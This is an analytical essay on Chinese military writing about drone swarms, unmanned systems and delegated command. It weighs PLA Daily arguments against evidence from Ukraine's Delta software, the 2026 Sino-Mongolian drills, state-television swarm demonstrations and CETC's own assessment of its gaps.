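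Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin proposed a more specific scheme on 18 October in *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026) ("Be good at drawing combat power from 'flexible command'"). They wrote that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. Under their scheme, a front-line unit's authority would widen automatically when a sudden threat appeared and narrow again when the situation settled. They also argued that long-range precision weapons can easily find and hit large, fixed command posts, and that a unit that already holds authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

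American officers have argued over a similar problem. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, objected that mission command starts with a bias towards decentralization and does not equip officers to judge where control should lie. Shi and Zhao avoid that bias by tying authority to the threat. But a person or a piece of software must still decide whether a threat is sudden enough to justify widening a unit's authority. The approval chain returns if higher headquarters must confirm that decision, but a unit that decides for itself can widen its own authority whenever it likes. Narrowing that authority is also difficult, because a unit whose communications are cut will not receive the order to give it up.

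On 2 November Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute, described how Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software, deals with part of this problem. According to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2026), a Ukrainian organization known as A2724 developed Delta before the Russian invasion, and it became public in October 2022. The cloud-based platform combines satellite images, radar, drone video and other data in real time. Xu and Feng wrote that "time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower". They said that a unit can hit a target it sees on Delta without asking for permission again, if the target is in the unit's assigned area and a superior has delegated the authority beforehand.

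DroneXL reports that the US Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, told the Senate that the Army could not match Delta. But Delta is a more complicated example of delegation than the PLA authors suggest. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (2026), by Noah Sylvia, attributes Ukraine's success less to AI than to integrating systems and data under strong authority. On this reading, front-line units can act freely because a higher authority has imposed a common system.

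Ukraine's own commanders think they delegate too little. Donald Hill's *Зміна парадигми українського командування* (2026) ("A paradigm shift in Ukrainian command") describes Mykhailo Drapatyi's plans to delegate more, decide faster and centralize less. Militarnyi's *DELTA Architect Artem Martynenko Becomes Drapatyi's Deputy* (2026) reported that Colonel Martynenko, an architect of the Delta software, became deputy commander-in-chief under Drapatyi in September 2026. If Ukraine still needs such a reform after years of using Delta, installing similar software would not by itself change how the PLA commands.

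US analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves, according to DroneXL. Inside a PLA unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, contrasts the PLA's top-down decisions with Western armies, where battlefield commanders can adapt to what they find. It also warns that political filtering may leave the PLA's AI systems working from incomplete or sanitized information. That would damage any copy of Delta, since a unit acting alone depends on an accurate shared picture.

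The PLA authors already concede much of this. Shi and Zhao keep strategic and campaign-level operations under centralized command and write that flexibility has "boundaries". In Xu and Feng's example, a superior must assign the area and delegate authority before the fighting. A Party committee could accept that arrangement, because it could approve the area, the kinds of target and the limits beforehand, and the commander would act within them. This could speed up routine strikes considerably, but it helps less in situations the committee did not foresee, which is where mission command is most useful.

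### Chosen cases and a war across a strait

PLA Daily's writers choose cases that suit their arguments. The newspaper used Nagorno-Karabakh to argue for the importance of speed in May 2021 and for counter-drone defence in July. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a paper from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organization, finds a deeper bias in how the PLA interprets foreign wars. The PLA already believed in intelligentized warfare and was investing in swarms before many of these wars began, so it sees success with drones as confirmation of that belief. ISW also thinks that the PLA's institutional culture, which discourages departures from high-level policy, makes it harder to adapt to lessons from abroad.

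A single well-documented case can still prove that something is possible. If a $50,000 drone gets past a Patriot battery even once, the battery is not a perfect defence. Estimating how often this happens requires counting the drones that failed too, which neither the 2021 essays nor the October article does. The command articles have a similar gap. They cite units that missed targets while waiting for approval, but a fair test would also include units that acted without approval and hit the wrong target.

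*智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* (2026) ("How to learn war from war in the intelligent age"), a PLA Daily essay of 3 November, describes a force learning as it fights, by analysing the enemy in real time, absorbing its own combat experience and repairing its weaknesses. Ukraine and Russia have had years to do this against each other. The PLA can copy a tactic that one of them developed this way, but by then the other side may already have found a counter to it.

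Geography limits the lessons further. Ukraine's front is on land, so drone crews can work a few kilometres from their targets and trucks can bring up more machines. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. Most of the small drones used over Ukrainian trenches could not cross it, so the PLA would have to launch them from ships or aircraft, or land them with the troops first. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to the opening of such a war. The Shahed is a closer parallel because it can fly much farther, but Taiwan could use drones of that kind too. Chinese landing ships would then be among the expensive targets, and the PLA would have to decide how many costly missiles to use to protect them.

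## What PLA exercises and displays have shown

PLA Daily's writers rely less on foreign wars and more on the PLA's own training when they argue for manned-unmanned teaming. Wang Bing's commentary *于无人之境，砺胜战刀锋* ("In the unmanned realm, hone a winning blade"), printed on 28 July 2026, starts from Steppe Partner 2026, an exercise that the Chinese and Mongolian armies held in Inner Mongolia from 30 May to 6 June. Wang Bing concludes that unmanned equipment, however automated or numerous, is still one part of a joint force and works well only when it fits into the wider combat system.

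Wang Bing supports this with an old maxim that victory depends on how a force divides and combines, not on its numbers. Four months earlier, the same newspaper printed the essay on winning by quantity. The two arguments are compatible if numbers help only a well-organized force, but they would lead to different procurement spending.

A play on words describes the division of labour between people and machines. People are good at *suanji* (算计), creative and flexible scheming that does not follow fixed rules, while machines are good at *jisuan* (计算), fast, precise and tireless calculation. Unmanned forces are therefore "an extension of people, not a replacement". Wang Bing wants commanders to train and test mixed groups together, and to break down the barrier between soldiers at the screens and soldiers in the field.

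### A squad with drones and robot wolves

Wang Bing's description of the drills follows a 9 June statement by Defence Ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang almost word for word. Both list unmanned reconnaissance and strike, a joint assault by people and machines, obstacle crossing and trench clearing. Zhang called the drills force-on-force training with laser engagement, in which soldiers fire lasers and sensors register the hits.

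China Youth Daily's *共铸和平利剑* (2026) ("Forging a sword of peace together") gives a much fuller account. On 2 June a Chinese vehicle commander, Chen Huan, led eight infantrymen in a demonstration for the Mongolian troops. Simulated shells disabled their fighting vehicle and the squad dismounted. Chen flew a drone over the enemy position to find its obstacles, weapons and troops. Soldiers then steered two small attack drones into a machine-gun post, and other drones dropped grenades into a trench. "Robot wolves", four-legged armed machines, gave covering fire and drew the enemy's fire so that the drones could locate its source. The squad crossed the obstacles behind smoke and fought its way through the trench.

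This fits Wang Bing's claim quite well. The machines took over some of the most dangerous tasks, but the squad still had nine people, who piloted the drones and took the ground. Chen also had the new burden of flying a drone while leading the squad. China Youth Daily gives no measure of how well one person can do both.

From what the account describes, the drones were not a swarm in the strict sense, because soldiers flew the attack drones themselves. Under Zhang and Wang's classification, even a much larger group flown this way would be a pseudo-swarm.

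The live-fire drill on 6 June was bigger, and unmanned equipment did a smaller share of the work. Yuan Jie, who commands a reconnaissance company, told China Youth Daily that the company used 16 sets of unmanned equipment to scout and to knock out outlying positions. According to Du Juan and Wang Lijun's PLA Daily report of 8 June, drones and robot wolves also covered a mixed team of Chinese and Mongolian snipers. Dozens of tanks and infantry fighting vehicles then made the main attack behind artillery fire. Engineers fired rocket charges to breach the obstacles, and a team of soldiers cleared the remaining ones and marked the lane.

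CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) describes drones and robot wolves attacking with support from armour and artillery, but the Chinese-language accounts describe something closer to an ordinary armoured assault with unmanned scouts and skirmishers. This is good evidence for manned-unmanned teaming, but not for Wang Jun and Yan's claim that unmanned platforms are becoming the main force.

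The enemy in the exercise was an illegal armed group with drones and net guns but, in these accounts, no heavy jamming. The drill ran from nine to ten in the morning and ended with the enemy wiped out. None of the accounts gives the number of drones lost, the share of attacks that missed or the result of the laser scoring on 2 June.

The agreement among these reports also adds little evidence, because the same people wrote several of them. Wang Lijun has bylines in PLA Daily and China Youth Daily, and Du Juan has bylines in PLA Daily and on the Xinhua report of 6 June. The ministry's page credits both writers.

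In a second example, from the explainer of 12 October 2026, Long and colleagues wrote that a brigade of the 82nd Group Army had combined its Mengshi assault vehicles with unmanned equipment. Mine-clearing vehicles and reconnaissance drones let the crews see beyond their own line of sight. The brigade developed three tactics: machines guide the crewed vehicles, machines accompany them, or crewed vehicles cover the machines.

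The third tactic is hard to reconcile with the case for expendable systems, since a crew that covers a machine accepts some risk to protect it. That risk may be justified for a mine-clearing vehicle, whose loss could stop the whole column. Long and colleagues wrote that the brigade's reconnaissance, strike and overall combat abilities had improved markedly, but gave no figures.

Other footage shows the PLA Army practising this kind of teaming in more than one setting. CGTN's *Chinese army tests human-unmanned team tactics in urban warfare drill* (2026) described an April exercise in a mock city, where drones and robots led the breach and assault. CGTN said the machines reduced risk and improved efficiency, but did not compare them with troops who attacked the same buildings unaided. In August, China Military Online, the PLA's own website, posted *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training*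 (2026), a video of soldiers training with robot dogs and small drones. The caption does not identify the unit or give the result.

The best-known example in the air comes from *Mengyuan* (梦远), a short film marking the PLA Air Force's 76th anniversary. It shows a GJ-11 drone flying with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D electronic-warfare aircraft. Long and colleagues, who cite the film, wrote that this trio could "kick in the door" for the aircraft behind it, with the J-16D jamming radars while the stealthy aircraft broke through. The film is evidence that the three can fly together, but it doesn't show whether the J-20's pilot can direct the drone or whether the drone can act on data from the other two.

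### Two swarms on state television

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, CCTV reported that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched together from several vehicles. The drones had trained offline, in simulators and in real flights. Some would scout, others would jam or act as decoys, and the rest would attack.

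The footage showed researchers watching the live status of multiple drones on a screen. The figure of 200 refers to how many drones one person can control, and Rediff does not say how many flew in the test. "Control" is also ambiguous, because one person can start a mission for 200 drones with a single order, but correcting them when they choose the wrong target is much harder.

The more important claim came from Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, who told CCTV that each drone carried its own algorithm and settled tasks with the others by "autonomous negotiation". In a test with electromagnetic interference, drones that met jamming could reportedly still plan their own routes and search an area together. If so, this was a true swarm rather than a centrally controlled one, and the test would support the argument that swarms need autonomy to survive jamming. But the claim covers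 searching, which is easier than striking, and Rediff's report does not say how strong the jamming was or how many drones completed the search.

CCTV's military channel showed the second system, Atlas, on 25 March. It consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. According to EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), each Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and one command vehicle can control up to 96. The launcher carried the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC).

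In the demonstration, Atlas scouted three similar-looking targets, launched drones, identified the command vehicle and hit it. A system that guessed would choose correctly a third of the time, and over ten filmed runs it would have a 98% chance of at least one correct hit to broadcast. The published account omits the number of runs. The test still shows that the parts of the system can work in sequence on a range, which is what the programme set out to demonstrate.

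The launcher releases a drone every three seconds, so a full load takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. If the drones fly at 150 km/h, a speed assumed for illustration, the first is almost 6 km away when the last one leaves. The early drones must either circle and wait or arrive ahead of the rest. Waiting uses energy and gives the defender time to react, but if the drones arrive in a stream, the swarm loses much of its advantage of numbers under Lanchester's square law. A second launcher working in parallel doubles the number of drones without lengthening the launch.

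PLA Daily published its essay on winning by quantity on 17 March, eight days before the Atlas broadcast. The essay's argument closely matches how Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator, described Atlas to Global Times. He said the system could overwhelm air defences by attacking in several waves from several directions. The essay cannot have inspired the launcher, which had already appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in 2024. The essayists may have had such systems in mind, or the essay and the launcher may both have drawn on the same foreign wars.

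### The manufacturer's own tests

The most useful criticism of these displays comes from CETC itself. In September, its Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an article, which Liang (2026) summarized for Global Times in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together easily impress people, but "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". It proposed judging a swarm by five abilities and admitted a gap in each.

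| Ability | What CETC considers mature | What CETC considers unfinished | What the January and March displays add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses and jamming | Mixed swarms in places where the enemy denies communications | A search under interference, with no figures |
| Situational awareness | Drones pool data and see through camouflage | Small targets in cluttered surroundings | One target picked out of three |
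| Planning and decisions | Routes, formations and task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms | New tactics against an adversary who adapts | Claims about switching tasks |
| Mission execution | Rapid launch, reconnaissance, strike and damage assessment | Coordination across air, land and sea, and between services | One complete sequence on a test range |
| Learning | Improvement through practice and simulated contests | Learning unaided during operations | Training before the flight |

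The third gap matters most, because a swarm that plans well against a passive target may plan badly against an enemy who moves, hides or sends false signals. Mixed swarms also matter for judging the newspaper. In October, Wang Jun and Yan described, as a way to fight, a force in which platforms at sea, in the air and on the ground share one web, but CETC, a leading Chinese manufacturer, regards this as future work. Liang reports that CETC's roadmap puts mixed swarms at the second stage, after swarms of identical drones have matured, and full integration across domains at the third.

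CETC has an interest in both praising Atlas and admitting its gaps, since praise helps it sell the product and admitting gaps helps it ask for research money. The admissions are still more informative than the praise, because a company gains little from inventing weaknesses in its own product. CETC also complained of duplicated projects, incompatible interfaces and too much hype across the industry. In November, PLA Daily printed Li Zuohu and Wang Kui's proposal for common data standards, which addresses the interface problem.

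### Parade vehicles and working vessels

The military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included separate formations of unmanned systems. CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025) described land machines for reconnaissance, assault, mine clearing and infantry squad support, which could be steered remotely or move on their own in groups. The maritime formation had unmanned submarines and mine-laying systems, which CGTN said could deploy covertly, impose blockades, identify targets independently and attack in groups.

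Spectators saw the machines driven past, so the parade was evidence of the hardware's existence, size and shape. Asia Society's *China’s Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* identifies two extra-large underwater vehicles, the HSU-100 and the mine-laying AJX-002, as well as truck-mounted drones that resembled "loyal wingmen" for fighter jets. The broadcaster described group attacks and independent identification of targets, but the parade did not demonstrate them.

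Before the parade, Major General Wu Zeke told reporters that all the equipment was Chinese-made and in active service, according to Aita Moriki of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. If that is right, the machines had moved beyond the prototype stage, but "in service" can mean anything from a few machines in a trial unit to hundreds in regular brigades.

Vessels at work provide better evidence on the maritime side. Covert Shores' *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)* (2026) examines images of a new PLA Navy minehunting boat. It is smaller than the type in the parade and has exercised beside the Type-529, an older uncrewed minesweeper that it will probably replace. Both the new boat and the parade type have a cockpit so that a crew can go aboard when needed. A frame at the stern lowers sonar, sweeping gear or small underwater vehicles into the water.

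This relates to one of the forum's oldest arguments, that machines should go where people would be in most danger. Minesweeping is an obvious example, and China took it up early. It has little to do with swarms. The optional cockpit suggests that the navy still expects to use crews on some trips.

Large underwater drones seem to be attracting heavy investment. *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (Rogoway, October 2026) reported that Guangzhou Shipyard International had built a smaller version of an earlier ship for carrying submarine-sized drones. Such ships can also launch and recover the drones, and Honrada (2026), in *China's new drone mothership targets US undersea edge*, interprets them as a challenge to American strength under water. A second ship is stronger evidence of commitment than any broadcast, because it takes a shipyard years and a lot of money to build. A submarine-sized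 drone with a ship to carry it is hardly expendable, which fits Pei and Shi's forecast that cheap and costly unmanned systems would grow together.

A Chinese team set a world record in November with a swarm of 116 underwater drones, according to *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026). Hively considered the performance "much more than a gimmick". It is relevant to what Chinese engineers can do, but Hively's account does not tie the team to the PLA.

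China News Service's *细看航展“无人军团”* (2026) ("A close look at the airshow's 'unmanned legion'") examined videos of ground vehicles for export, which the organizers of the Zhuhai airshow released in late 2026. One tracked vehicle carried dozens of small loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. A low eight-wheeled vehicle carried several small drones in three boxes, one of which opened during the demonstration. Wang Liyu, a commentator, told the agency that electric and hybrid drives from China's car industry made such vehicles smaller, quieter and cooler. A few weeks earlier, Wang Jun and Yan had recommended mature commercial technology for the same sort of machine. The airshow proves that Chinese firms offer such vehicles for sale, but not that the PLA has bought any.

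### Drones as scouts and as targets

In footage from August 2026 relevant to the kill web, the last episode of the PLA documentary series *Zhisheng* ("Victory") showed three Air Force reconnaissance drones, the GJ-3A, the WZ-10 and the WZ-7. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) reported that they supplied intelligence to the Army, Navy and Rocket Force. The narrator described two aircraft returning after a mission while the GJ-3A took over the tracking.

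That was a planned relay. A kill web also has to work when the enemy shoots down the drone doing the tracking, and the broadcast did not cover this. Wang Yanan, an outside expert who edits an aviation magazine, told Global Times that AI in the command system could now produce the best plan of operations within seconds or tens of seconds, but the drone footage did not show this.

People's Daily Online's Japanese edition reports that Li Zhengwei, of an Air Force brigade in the Southern Theater Command, has been moving a drone unit from single missions towards supporting the whole combat system. Wang Bing had asked for the same change ten days earlier, but the report describes work already under way.

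Other August footage, in China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), showed Army drones scouting and striking an unmanned surface vessel. The vessel was the target, so the footage gives no information about the PLA's own unmanned boats, but it shows the Army practising against a weapon that could threaten a landing fleet.

On 4 October, CCTV showed a brigade of the 75th Group Army defending itself against a swarm. In *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*, Feng (2026) reported that radar picked up a dense group of drones flying very low. Lasers and microwaves disrupted the formation, interceptor drones went after those that broke through, and anti-aircraft guns fired at the rest. The PLA evidently does not expect any single weapon to stop a swarm, which supports the argument that swarms favour the attacker. However, most of these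 weapons are much cheaper to fire than a Patriot missile, which helps the defender.

Feng's account does not say how large the swarm was, how many drones each weapon destroyed, how many got through, or whether the swarm could change its route after the microwaves struck. A better trial would set a unit like this one against an Atlas battery, let both sides choose their tactics, and count the losses. The PLA can run such contests and publish the results, as Hu Jian's 2019 article on brigade exercises showed, but no comparable result has appeared for its swarms.

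The number of units is just as unclear. Long and colleagues call scale the foundation for new kinds of forces, and write that quantity must build up before quality can change. As examples, they cite the hypersonic missiles in the 2025 parade and American plans to enlarge the Space Force. They don't say how many drones or swarm launchers the PLA has, or how many brigades are trained to use them.
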